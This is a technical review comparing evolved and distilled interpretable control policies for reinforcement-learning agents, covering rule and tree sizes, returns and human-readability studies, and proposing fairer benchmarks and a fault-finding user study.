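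Ernest and colleagues illustrate the saving with four inputs of four words each and an output of five words. By their count, which treats each output word separately, a single system needs 1,280 rules and two linked systems need 96. By the more usual count of one rule per combination of input words, the figures are 256 and 32. Splitting the system loses nothing only if some outputs don't depend on some inputs. Otherwise the linked systems miss interactions that a single system could represent. Ernest and colleagues concede that a perfectly trained single system would do at least as well, but nobody could train one.

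The LETHA controller defends a squadron of simulated ground-attack aircraft by choosing between lasers and missiles to stop incoming fire. It consists of eight fuzzy systems, which a genetic algorithm tunes by optimising a string of 448 digits. One large fuzzy system would need a string of 6.58 × 10¹⁴ digits.

One of the eight systems combines three levels of mission time left with three levels of known threats, and tells the squadron to act cowardly, normally or bravely. Anyone can read its nine combinations in a minute. However, the researchers, rather than evolution, discovered the need for this system. They added it when they noticed that the squadron was losing aircraft to save ammunition it no longer needed. The meaning of "cowardly" also depends partly on ordinary code outside the rules, which sends 12 counters against a group of six missiles. Ernest and colleagues call the controllers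 easy for operators to understand. That is plausible for each small system, but would need testing for all eight together with the code around them.

ALPHA applies the same method on a larger scale. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes how it flies four fighters against two opponents with longer-range missiles and support from a radar plane. ALPHA receives more than 150 inputs. With four words for each input, a full grid would have over 10⁹⁰ cells.

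ALPHA has separate branches for tactics, firing, evasion, situational awareness and defensiveness. In the defensiveness branch, one fuzzy system estimates a threat's effective range from its distance and the altitudes of both aircraft. Another combines this range with the threat's direction and rate of turn to rate the danger from 0 to 100 per cent. If each input were described by one of four words, the two systems would have 128 rules between them, while a single grid over the same five measurements would have 1,024. A pilot would also recognise the effective range that links the two systems, because people chose it.

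Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, flew the two opposing aircraft against ALPHA repeatedly. He had easily beaten the Air Force Research Laboratory's previous controller, but he never scored a kill against ALPHA and was shot down every time. This evidence is limited because Lee is also an author of the paper and helped develop ALPHA's tactics, and because Ernest and Cohen leave formal results to later publications. They argue that fuzzy rules make decisions transparent and that software can translate the rules into logical formulas for verification. But they give no rule count and report no test of whether pilots or engineers can follow the rules.

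ALPHA therefore shows that evolution can tune a fuzzy controller with a very large number of inputs once people have divided up the problem. Experts also contributed tactics, and the designers used known solutions and common-sense shortcuts wherever they had them, so it is impossible to tell how much of the controller's compactness comes from evolution.

Heider (2025), in *Disentangling the model selection tasks for improved explainability*, asked future users with a stake in a manufacturing process what kind of model they wanted. They preferred readable models to black boxes, and their answers suggested that classifier systems should suit them well. However, the major existing systems could not produce the kind of model they described, which was a reason for developing SupRB. These preferences are useful to know, but they don't establish that people can read the models they prefer.

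### An experiment on growth

Researchers could settle the question by enlarging a control task in three ways. One series of tasks would make the map bigger, as Bishop and colleagues did. A second would keep the map and add inputs that do not affect the best move, and a third would add inputs that do. For each task, researchers would set a target, such as 95 per cent of the optimal return on episodes not used in training, and look for the smallest policy that reaches it.

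A test of this question would have to let the length of the rule sets vary, which Bishop and colleagues name as a next step for PPL-ST. XCS would be compacted only if its designers then tested and ran the compacted version. All systems would get the same number of simulated steps, and none would have the problem divided up for it. The comparison should include a plain table, a distilled tree and the smallest adequate network, and should count both the rules and every number a reader needs.

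If the evolved policies stayed the same size when given useless extra inputs and grew slowly when given useful ones, evolution would be finding the task's structure by itself. If they grew nearly as fast as a full fuzzy grid, people would still have to supply that structure for large tasks, as they did for ALPHA.

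## How distilled rules compare in size and performance

If distillation reliably produced short rule sets that kept the network's return, people who need to inspect an agent would have little reason to evolve rules. Researchers have measured size and return far more systematically for distilled policies than for evolved ones. The largest set of measurements comes from Kohler and colleagues, who distilled about 40,000 policies on 16 tasks.

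### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler and colleagues took their teachers from a public collection of trained networks. The tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games with object positions as inputs. For every task, they fitted 15 kinds of student: a linear policy, five sizes of ordinary decision tree, five sizes of tree that test weighted sums of the inputs, and four sizes of small network. The trees ranged from 4 to 128 nodes. About 35,000 of the policies are for classic control and only 400 are for Atari.

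The researchers had to rewrite every student policy in plain Python because timings of the originals mean little. A software library runs the originals through optimised routines, and policies of the same kind took about equally long whether they had few parameters or many. Kohler and colleagues similarly criticise studies that compare how long it takes to prove properties of trees and networks, because the proofs use different software.

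Trees scored better on time per decision because each decision uses only a small part of the tree, while small networks could score better on size because they take fewer lines to write out. For LunarLander, which has eight inputs and four actions, a network with two hidden layers of four units has 76 numbers, and every decision uses all of them. A balanced tree with 64 leaves has 63 thresholds, but each decision uses only six. Written out in full, the network takes about a dozen lines of sums, while the tree has 63 comparisons and 64 leaf actions and takes well over 100 lines.

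Size in bytes may also slightly exaggerate the length of trees. Kohler and colleagues formatted the programs in Python's standard style, which indents each level of questions further than the one above, so some of a deep tree's bytes may be blank space.

No kind of student policy had the best return in every environment. Small networks tended to do best on classic control and trees on the Atari games. On both measures of readability, a network gave the best compromise between return and readability on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. Up to a point, simpler policies did about as well as complex ones on LunarLander, and only fairly simple policies solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that limiting complexity can help a policy generalise.

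On classic control tasks, the students almost always matched their teachers. On the robots and Atari games, the average student scored well below its teacher, even with the best distillation method. These averages include the smallest students, so a tree could still perform well on a particular robot. Some fairly simple policies did solve HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs.

### What the number of inputs explains

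Kohler and colleagues also asked which features of a task predict how readable its good policies are. They trained a statistical model to predict each policy's time and size from seven features, such as the number of inputs, the number of actions and the teacher's reward. The number of inputs was the strongest predictor of both, accounting for 81 per cent of the model's predictive power for time and 36 per cent for size.

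Linear policies and networks multiply every input by a weight at every step, so the result for time partly follows from their design. For size, three features related to reward accounted for 48 per cent, more than the number of inputs did. With only 16 tasks, the model could also use almost any feature to tell them apart. The analysis therefore supports the view that inputs matter, but it can't show how quickly a policy has to grow as inputs are added.

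The hardest case was Seaquest, an Atari game in which the agent receives 180 inputs and chooses among 18 actions. None of the distilled policies reached the 2,000 points that counted as solving it. This result covers only small policies, with trees of at most 128 nodes and networks whose hidden layers had at most 16 units. A tree with several thousand leaves might have reached 2,000 points, but it would be too large for most people to read.

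### Pruning what the agent rarely uses

Another approach is to distil a large tree and then prune it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) let their trees grow to 1,024 leaves. The table gives average rewards for eight of their ten tasks before pruning.

| Task | Teacher network | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
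| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 262 | 236 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the simpler tasks, the trees nearly matched their teachers. On HalfCheetah and the walking robot Walker2d, they lost about half the reward, probably because 1,024 leaves were too few. In ordinary LunarLander, the tree did much better than its teacher, which Ringer and Tokic tentatively attribute to overfitting in the network. But that teacher is a poor standard for judging the tree, because it averaged 149 when 200 counts as success.

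Their best pruning method assumes that an agent needs its rarely visited nodes least, and tests each cut by running the policy:

1. The algorithm runs the policy and counts how often it visits each node of the tree.
2. It picks a batch of the least visited nodes. The size of the batch is roughly the square root of the size of the tree.
3. It removes the batch and measures the average reward of the smaller tree.
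4. If the reward is too low, it puts the nodes back, splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. This continues until it has found the nodes that the policy can't do without.
5. It merges neighbouring leaves that choose the same action, then counts visits again.

When no further cut works, the algorithm tries again to remove the nodes it had to keep earlier, and it stops if none can be removed. The reward test is necessary because a rarely visited node can be vital. For example, a rule that fires only once in an episode may keep the pole from falling.

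The lowest acceptable reward at each step is

R_min = min(max(R_last − Δ, Φ), Γ)

Here R_last is the reward of the previous tree, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is an absolute floor, and Γ is the original tree's reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree scores 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160, so Γ is 190. After a tree that scores 195, the next must reach 185. After one that scores 165, the next must reach 160 instead of 155. If a tree scores 220 through luck, the next needs only 190, so a lucky score doesn't block all further pruning. Many small losses can still add up, as long as the reward stays above the floor.

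This method did better than cutting the tree at a fixed depth or removing branches according to how mixed their training examples were, at least on most tasks. On CartPole, it got down to six leaves without losing reward. The continuous version of LunarLander, in which the engines have adjustable power, gave a stranger result:

| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
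| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

The 32-leaf tree kept 87 per cent of the original reward and did much better than the 116-leaf tree. If each score is an average over 100 episodes, as in the benchmark by Kohler and colleagues, that difference is too large to be luck. The smaller tree may have done better because early cuts left branches that steered the lander badly and later cuts removed them. The difference between the 32-leaf and 31-leaf trees is less certain. If the 32-leaf tree is picked because it has the best score of its size, it will probably score somewhat lower in new episodes.

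Pruning can only delete parts of a tree, so it can't move a threshold to make up for a missing branch. This may explain why pruning got no further than six leaves on CartPole, where VIPER had distilled a tree with a single test years earlier. On MountainCar, Ringer and Tokic allowed a distilled tree up to 2,048 leaves, but it stopped growing at 340, presumably because it then reproduced all the recorded actions. Three fuzzy rules can solve this task, so most of those leaves must describe details of the network's behaviour that hardly affect the return.

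### Evolving trees instead of distilling them

Sizes measured in leaves, lines of code and fuzzy rules are hard to compare, but evolution can also produce decision trees, which can be measured in leaves. In *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees* (Custode and Iacca, 2020), an evolutionary algorithm chooses the tests in the tree, and Q-learning chooses the action at each leaf. Q-learning updates its estimates of the return in much the same way as XCS.

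Each candidate is a list of whole numbers, which an algorithm translates into a tree using a grammar. One number might determine whether a branch ends in a leaf or leads to another test, and the next might determine which input that test uses. The algorithm then runs the tree for some episodes and uses the rewards to learn which action works best at each leaf. Children inherit the list but not the learned actions. Evolution therefore only has to find a useful way to divide up the states, which is a smaller search than finding the tests and actions together.

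Custode and Iacca ran the method ten times per task and tested the best tree from each run on 100 new episodes. On CartPole, all ten trees that test one input at a time averaged at least 475 out of 500, the standard for success. One of the best has only two conditions, which test the pole's angle and angular velocity. When the researchers extended the episodes from 500 steps to 10,000, the ten trees' averages ranged from 689 to 5,846 steps, so even those with a perfect score had not stabilised the pole.

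Trees that test weighted sums did much better in the long episodes, and eight of the ten never dropped the pole. One of them pushes right if

0.274 × cart position + 0.543 × cart velocity + 0.904 × pole angle + 0.559 × pole angular velocity > 0.169

and otherwise left. This has the same form as the rule that MoËT distilled from a network.

On MountainCar, however, one-input questions did better than weighted sums, with seven of ten runs reaching the success score of −110 compared with four of ten. Two of the other weighted-sum runs ended at −200. Two actions in one leaf had almost equal estimates, and an update late in training reversed their order, which ruined the policy.

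On LunarLander, Custode and Iacca found no settings that gave satisfactory trees when each question tested a single input. When the questions tested weighted sums of inputs, all ten runs averaged more than 200, and the best averaged 272. Judging by its reported complexity score, the best tree has roughly four questions, each with up to eight weights. It has very few leaves, but a reader has to work through sums of positions, speeds and angles to follow it.

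They also pruned their trees based on use, but more simply than Ringer and Tokic did. They ran each finished tree for 100 episodes, deleted every node that went unvisited and merged leaves with the same action. Pruning is therefore as easy to apply to evolved rules as to distilled ones. But an unvisited node might still matter in a rare emergency, so an inspector should keep the original tree and check what the pruning removed.

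### Starting evolution from distilled trees

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Evolutionary Decision Trees* (Costa, 2025) combines distillation with evolution. The method uses DAgger to distil trees from a network, prunes them, and adds them to a starting population that also includes random trees. Evolution then removes branches, adds questions, moves thresholds and changes actions, so it can make adjustments that pruning can't.

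A tree's fitness is

average return − standard deviation of the return − α × number of nodes

where α sets the price of an extra node. As in SAMUEL, subtracting the standard deviation favours consistent results.

This method solved MountainCar with a seven-node tree (three tests and four leaves). On LunarLander it succeeded 90 per cent of the time with trees that test one input at a time, where Custode and Iacca had needed weighted sums of inputs. It also matched the best neural networks on a crop fertilisation task. These results suggest that distillation and evolution work well together, since a network can supply good starting behaviour and evolution can search for shorter rules that produce it.

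### MountainCar and LunarLander side by side

Researchers have used both evolution and distillation to produce policies for MountainCar and for the version of LunarLander with four discrete actions. The table lists some of these policies, with the distilled trees unpruned.

| Task | Policy | Size | Average return | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Evolved fuzzy rules | 3 rules | −96.2 | 30 starts also used in training |
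| MountainCar | Evolved rule list | 5 rules | −88.7 | a single run |
| MountainCar | Evolved tree | 7 leaves | −101.7 | 100 new episodes |
| MountainCar | Distilled tree, small | at most 32 leaves | −94.2 | ten training sets |
| MountainCar | Distilled tree, large | up to 340 leaves | −102 | number of episodes not given |
| LunarLander | Evolved code | 59 lines | 143.6 | apparently 10 episodes |
| LunarLander | Evolved tree with weighted sums | about 5 leaves | 272.1 | 100 new episodes |
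| LunarLander | Distilled tree | up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | number of episodes not given |

The fuzzy rules come from Bishop and colleagues, the rule list from *BASIL* and the code from Guo and colleagues. Both evolved trees come from Custode and Iacca. Li and colleagues distilled the small MountainCar tree, and Ringer and Tokic distilled the two large trees.

These scores are not a sound basis for ranking the policies, because the MountainCar tasks and the selection of policies differ. Bishop and colleagues allowed only pushes to the left or right, while the other versions also let the car coast. The fuzzy policy is the best from 30 runs and each evolved tree is the best from ten, while the small distilled tree's score comes from ten repetitions with different data.

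BASIL's −88.7 is the best MountainCar score, but also the least convincing. It is better than the −96 that Bishop and colleagues calculated for a near-optimal policy, so the test episodes probably had unusually easy starts. BASIL ranked its candidates on only five episodes each.

Its five rules amount to pushing whichever way the car is rolling, and left if it is standing still. The first rule pushes right if the car is rolling right. If it isn't, one of two other rules pushes left almost everywhere. Another rule applies only if the car is rolling left at exactly top speed near the goal, which is nearly impossible. The last applies only beyond position 0.60, but the episode ends at 0.50. Hein and colleagues' one-word equation expresses nearly the same strategy. A reader can work all this out from the printed rules, which is an advantage of these rules. However, the fitness score penalised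 extra conditions and still did not remove the useless ones.

The sizes, like the scores, are hard to compare. The searches behind the fuzzy rules and BASIL's list both rewarded short policies, while Ringer and Tokic set only a loose upper limit before pruning. The tree with at most 32 leaves suggests that much of the difference between three rules and 340 leaves comes from this choice. Gevaert and colleagues' distilled fuzzy policy for MountainCar had only two rules. The units also differ. A fuzzy rule relies on definitions of its words, a line of code can contain several comparisons, and a leaf makes sense only with the questions that lead to it.

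The policies also took different amounts of computation to find. Evolving the fuzzy rules could take millions of episodes, and evolving the code required a language model as well. Ringer and Tokic started from trained networks, so the results don't include the computation used to train them.

Evolution produced both the lowest and the highest scores in the LunarLander rows, so knowing that a policy was evolved is little help in predicting how well it will perform. The form of the policy, the search budget and the way candidates learn all matter, and the table can't separate their effects.

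### Evolving and copying under the same conditions

In the closest thing to a direct test, Hein and colleagues evolved some equations to maximize return and others to copy a neural network. The copies did worse, even though their search used populations ten times as large. Both searches used the same mathematical building blocks and complexity measure, with ten runs per task.

This result favours evolving a policy directly, but the copying search was seriously handicapped by learning only from states the network had visited. Kohler and colleagues found this approach less effective than DAgger. On the industrial benchmark, the researchers also fitted a separate equation to each of the three control settings, although the settings have to work together. The experiment therefore shows that direct evolution beats a weak form of distillation, and DAgger or VIPER might have narrowed the gap considerably.

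Custode and Iacca compared their MountainCar trees with one that Dhebar and colleagues had fitted to a network's actions by using an evolutionary algorithm to find curved boundaries. That tree scored −128.9 with a complexity of 66.8. Custode and Iacca's best tree with weighted sums was better and simpler, scoring −106.0 with a complexity of 46.8. However, the figures come from separate experiments, and Dhebar and colleagues' method has a further stage that adjusts the tree to raise its return.

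Copying can also fall short because a teacher's strategy may have no short description, as the tic-tac-toe result suggested. *SPOT* (2025), which presents a way to find optimal decision trees, calls this the imitation gap. Evolution avoids it by scoring each small policy on its own return, although the search may still miss the best policy.

For evolved if-then rules and trees distilled with DAgger or VIPER, no comparison under a single protocol seems to exist.

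### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use a fixed version of each task and a single form of policy, such as trees that test one input at a time. Researchers would use evolution and distillation separately to search for the best tree with at most 4 leaves, then 8, 16, 32 and 64. They could then compare returns at equal size without having to convert fuzzy rules into an equivalent number of leaves.

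A comparison should count every simulated step, including those used to train the teacher. Vos and Verwer estimate that VIPER used about 4.7 million steps in their tests, on top of its teacher's training. But an engineer who already has a good network can distil it without training it again, so it would make sense to report the count with and without the teacher's steps. The comparison should also include computing time and calls to language models.

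A fair comparison between distillation and evolution should use a strong teacher and a method such as DAgger or VIPER for distillation, and should allow pruning for both approaches. It should also include Costa's combination of the two as a third method. If the combination outperformed distillation alone at the same policy size and total compute, evolution would be useful even to people who prefer to start with a neural network.

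In a more reliable comparison, researchers would choose each final policy on one set of episodes, test it on another, and report all runs instead of only the best. The test sets would have to be much larger than those in most of these studies. Researchers need about 350 episodes per policy to distinguish a 70 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one with reasonable confidence, but Guo and colleagues seem to have used ten. CartPole episodes should run for 10,000 steps, because 500 are too few to distinguish a stable controller from one that will eventually drop the pole.

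On small tasks such as FrozenLake, researchers could also use Vos and Verwer's method to calculate the best possible tree of a given depth. Comparing each method's tree with that one would show how much return is lost because small trees are limited, and how much because the search missed a better tree.

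## Whether people can follow the rules

The comparisons so far measured readability by counting rules, leaves or bytes, and researchers often conclude from such counts alone that people will find a model easy to interpret. For example, *SupRB in the context of rule-based machine learning methods* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2023) calls SupRB the easiest of four systems to interpret because its models were the smallest. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* warns that equating comprehensibility with low complexity can produce models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible.

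Experiments can test whether people can follow the rules by measuring whether they like a rule set, correctly predict what it will do, or find faults in it. Most of the experiments measure liking and prediction, but someone inspecting an agent mainly needs to find faults.

### What slows readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that users in an earlier study preferred decision tables to trees and rules, and answered more accurately with them on a credit-scoring problem. That study was *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011). If this holds for controllers, merging table entries into fewer rules, as Fuzzy MoCoCo does, could make a small policy harder to use. Merging would also save little space when the policy is only a 4×4 grid of moves.

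To find out which properties of a rule set make it hard to follow, Lage and colleagues kept one format, if-then rules, and varied its parts. A comparison of formats can't isolate those properties. They wrote the rules by hand to recommend meals or medicines for an alien in an invented world, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule recommends dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy.

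Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed a practice round and stayed attentive. Participants answered three kinds of question: what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, and whether changing one observation would change that verdict. The table gives the researchers' estimates of the extra time per correct answer, in seconds.

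| Change | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line in the rule set | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Asking about a changed observation instead of a prediction | 14 to 20 | 9 to 21 |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. Each one took readers about as much time as five or six extra lines. Naming these combinations slowed people down by a further 8 to 13 seconds compared with writing them out in full each time, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to help. The effect of repetition was not statistically significant, and the effect of length was significant in only one of the two settings.

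This is a disadvantage for fuzzy rules, which are short because they use words like "left" and "low" that the reader has to look up elsewhere. But an operator who works with the same controller every day would learn its vocabulary, whereas these participants were told that each question was about a new alien. Named concepts probably become easier to use with practice, but the experiment can't show how much easier.

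Each extra line adds little time, but the time adds up in long rule sets. At 1.1 seconds per line, looking through the 616 rules that XCS kept on one 8×8 FrozenLake map would take about 11 minutes per decision, before working out the vote. This is only a rough estimate, because the longest rule set Lage and colleagues tested had 10 lines plus any definitions.

None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed and the practice round had already removed people who struggled. The type of question did have an effect. In the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were four to five times lower for questions about a changed observation than for plain predictions, even though guessing would get half of the changed-observation questions right. Inspectors often ask this kind of question, such as what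 a lander would do if it were falling slightly faster.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a clear model helps people notice when it is wrong. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and in each group some participants saw the formula while others saw only its output. The predicted prices were the same in all conditions, with one exception near the end of the test, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

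The two-input formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. As expected, people who saw it were best at predicting the model's output. But they were no more likely than people with the eight-input black box to follow the model on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who saw only the output. The result held when prices were scaled down to typical American levels, but disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants wrote their own estimates before they saw the model.

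Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People with the formula again did worse if they didn't see the message, but did about as well as everyone else if they did.

The participants were laypeople using a formula to estimate prices, not to look for faults, so engineers reading if-then rules might do better. The researchers could see from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the misleading apartment. Seeing the formula therefore helped the researchers find a weakness, but it seems to have distracted the participants from estimating prices. With controllers, an operator who watches a machine all day is more like the participants, while an engineer who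 reviews a policy before release is more like the researchers.

### Readers of control policies

Several groups have tested tree policies with people. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) compared a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network as decision aids. People rated the tree and the list as more helpful than the network and worked faster with them.

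*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports a similar result for policies that control a car's acceleration and lane changes. Participants worked out the outputs for three cases with each of three models: a tree, the same kind of tree written as a paragraph, and a network. In both domains tested, they were faster and more accurate with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated them as more interpretable.

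These studies confirm that people can follow a small tree by hand more easily than a network. However, an inspector would run a network in a simulator, plot its actions or use probes like those in the Sokoban research, rather than work through its calculations by hand. The studies did not include people with such tools.

The best format also depends on the reader. In a study with 231 online participants, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared trees, programs and texts as explanations of an agent's actions. On average, prediction scores were 2.5 points higher with trees than with one of the text versions, and 1.4 points higher with programs. But participants with little computing experience scored 2.2 points lower with trees than with that text, and 1.4 points lower with programs. Participants also found programs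 the hardest format to use. A plant operator and a software engineer might therefore need different versions of the same policy, and someone would have to check that the versions agree.

In the most recent study, a correct prediction may show only that a person can compare numbers. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, asked 50 people to work out which action a tree would choose in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. A neural network first compresses the screen into 16 unnamed numbers. One of the four questions gave feature 12 as 6,892.513, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 2 as 6,187.522. These values fit a tree in an earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025). To follow that tree, the reader checks that feature 12 is below 14,173.283, feature 4 is below 2,304.729 and feature 2 is below 6,694.608, and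 arrives at action 7.

Even a perfect score would show only that people can follow the tree's branches, which anyone who can compare numbers can do without knowing that the game has ghosts in it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. They also used a language model to put the tree's decisions into words. One of the resulting explanations, that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs, is fluent but adds no information to the tree.

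Participants may also not have read the policy that the 2026 paper evaluates. The tree printed in that paper has thresholds such as 0.81 and 20.08, which don't match the values in the questions participants answered, so they seem to have used a tree made with the older method. That method fitted its trees for this game to only 36 points. The printed 2026 tree also has only three levels, while the reported scores come from the full tree. A reader who follows the short version correctly can therefore still get the controller's action wrong.

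### From one decision to a sequence

Most of these tests concern single decisions, but someone inspecting a controller often needs to know where a series of decisions leads. A reader who gets each decision right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has a 36 per cent chance of tracing 20 decisions without a mistake. A reader who has to update the state by hand after each move will probably do worse. A simulator can update the state, but then the reader is partly watching the agent instead of reading its rules.

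*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) comes closer to testing sequences. It describes a way to summarise the tasks that cooperating agents carry out and their order. In a study with 20 participants, the summaries improved answers to questions about how the agents coordinate, compared with separate flowcharts for each agent. Participants showed only a limited preference for the summaries, even though, before giving their ratings, they had learned how accurate their answers were. The researchers suggest this is because flowcharts are more familiar.

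Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a test of understanding. They can also reflect the conditions of the experiment. Lage and colleagues found that participants gave better ratings to rule sets they could use faster, but note that online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study that asked for judgements and predictions separately. Participants watched two simulated rescue agents, read explanations of their behaviour, and judged whether each explanation was reasonable and helpful. They were also asked for the agent's next move "according to the explanation". An answer can be correct even if the agent does something else, so this question tests whether people understand the explanation but not whether the explanation is true.

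### Evolved rules still lack a reader test

These experiments used rules written by hand, trees trained with gradients, distilled trees and summaries. No study of evolved classifier rules or fuzzy controllers described in this report timed readers or scored their answers. Hein and colleagues inspected their own fuzzy policies. Ernest and Cohen had a pilot fly against ALPHA, but the pilot did not read its rules. Graduate students reviewed evolved code for Hu and colleagues and gave their opinions of it.

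The Augsburg group has paid more attention to users than most. Heider's survey of future users in manufacturing recorded their preferences but did not test their comprehension. In their 2023 paper, Heider and colleagues make the plausible but untested claim that experienced machine operators will reject recommendations that contradict their knowledge unless the model gives enough evidence. They also note that even a small rule set can be hard to read if its rules contain complicated conditions or formulas, or obscure input variables.

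The tree studies offer some indirect support for evolved rules. A short ordered list, such as the one for FrozenLake in the first section, closely resembles the rule lists that Silva and colleagues tested, and whether evolution or gradients produced it makes no difference to a reader. The support is weaker for XCS, SupRB and fuzzy controllers, because their readers have to combine several overlapping rules, which tracing a tree doesn't require.

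### Language models as readers

Tests with people are slow and expensive, especially if the readers need to know both programming and the task. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, propose using language models as readers instead:

1. One model receives a program and explains it in ordinary language, without going through it line by line.
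2. A second model checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon.
3. A third model sees only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to rebuild the program. It makes five attempts.
4. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original program and the best of the five attempts.

Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 for all three roles. They first tried ten simple programming problems, each with a clear solution and a deliberately unreadable one from a contest for obscure code. All the clear programs scored 1 and all the obscure ones scored 0.

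They then tested 20 policies that a search algorithm had written for MicroRTS, a small strategy game. The policies rebuilt from explanations chose the same action as the originals in about 94 per cent of states. When the researchers added 10 useless lines to each policy, agreement fell to 87 per cent. With 23 useless lines it fell to 73 per cent, the same as for a different policy picked at random from the collection.

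The score therefore responds to clutter, which is common in evolved rules, as BASIL's useless MountainCar rules showed. But Bashir and colleagues validated the score against code they had deliberately made worse, not against human readers. They acknowledge that a language model may know more about strategy games than a beginner, or less about an unusual programming language than the engineer who uses it. They also warn against using the score as a training target, since the models could learn to pass the program along in a form people can't read.

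Another problem is that a program's score can rise as AI models improve, even though the program is no easier for a person to read. Current models are much better at reading code than GPT-4 was, and could probably rebuild some programs that most people would find baffling. Researchers could keep using an old model as a fixed standard, but they would still need human results to interpret its scores.

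The method can also miss a misunderstanding. In one example, the original policy gives top priority to training workers. The explanation left this out, and the rebuilt policy gives other units priority instead. The rebuilt policy still behaved identically by the researchers' measures, because the policy trains its workers early in the game, when the player lacks the resources for anything else or can't build it. A reader with the same misunderstanding would pass a prediction test based on ordinary games. The mistake would matter only in unusual situations, where an inspector most needs to be right.

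Kohler and colleagues' measures of size and running time are easier to obtain, but have similar limits. They checked the measures against the conclusions of earlier user studies, such as the finding that people understand trees more easily than equations, and did not test new readers. A computer compares an unnamed feature with a threshold as quickly as it compares a speed, and it doesn't need to look up what "low" means, although definitions slowed readers most in the alien experiment. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves, acknowledge that a larger tree with clear attributes could be more readable than a smaller one, and call for user studies to find out which measures track understanding.

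### A study with planted faults

A study that settled the question would give readers policies with known faults and measure how many of the faults they find. LunarLander would be a suitable task, because its inputs are physical quantities and evolution, distillation and deep reinforcement learning can all produce good policies for it. The study would compare evolved rule lists, evolved fuzzy rules, evolved code, distilled trees and networks. Everyone would have the same simulator, and readers of the networks would also have probes and plots. A control group would have only the simulator, to show how many more faults people find when they can read a policy as well as watch it run.

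Researchers could plant faults through training, for example by never starting the lander to the left of the pad, because faults edited in by hand might look different from the rules around them. They would then keep only policies that land equally well in ordinary test episodes and fail equally badly in the untrained region. Some faults should be visible in a single rule, and others should appear only over several steps, such as hovering until time runs out. A third of the policies might have no planted fault, so that readers who report problems everywhere don't get a high score.

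Each reader would first predict the policy's actions in a few states and then trace a short sequence. Half of the readers would then search for faults within a time limit, while the other half would supervise a series of landings and intervene when they expected trouble. The apartment experiments suggest that these two groups could get very different results from the same rules. Readers who reported a fault would have to name a state that triggers it, so that the researchers could check it in the simulator. Readers would give their ratings after finishing these tasks.

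The readers should include both engineers and operators, and should be given enough practice to learn any special vocabulary. If each reader inspected one faulty policy, the researchers would need about 95 readers per format to distinguish a detection rate of 60 per cent from one of 40 per cent with reasonable confidence. They would need fewer if each reader inspected several policies.

Evolved rules would pass this test if people who read them found clearly more faults than people who had only the simulator, without raising more false alarms, and found at least as many faults as people who read distilled trees. If readers of the rules predicted single actions well but found no more faults than the simulator-only group, the rules would help explain decisions but add little to an inspection.

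## What readable rules give an overseer

An overseer has to predict what an agent will do, find and correct its faults, and prove that it stays within certain limits. Most of the evidence on these tasks comes from distilled trees, but much of it also applies to evolved rules of the same form.

### Predicting many states at once

With readable rules, an overseer can predict a policy's actions in many states at once. "IF row = 3 THEN right" covers a whole row of the FrozenLake map, and a rule about a lander's height and speed covers more states than anyone could test one by one. Predicting a single action doesn't require rules, since anyone with a copy of a network can run it on the state in question.

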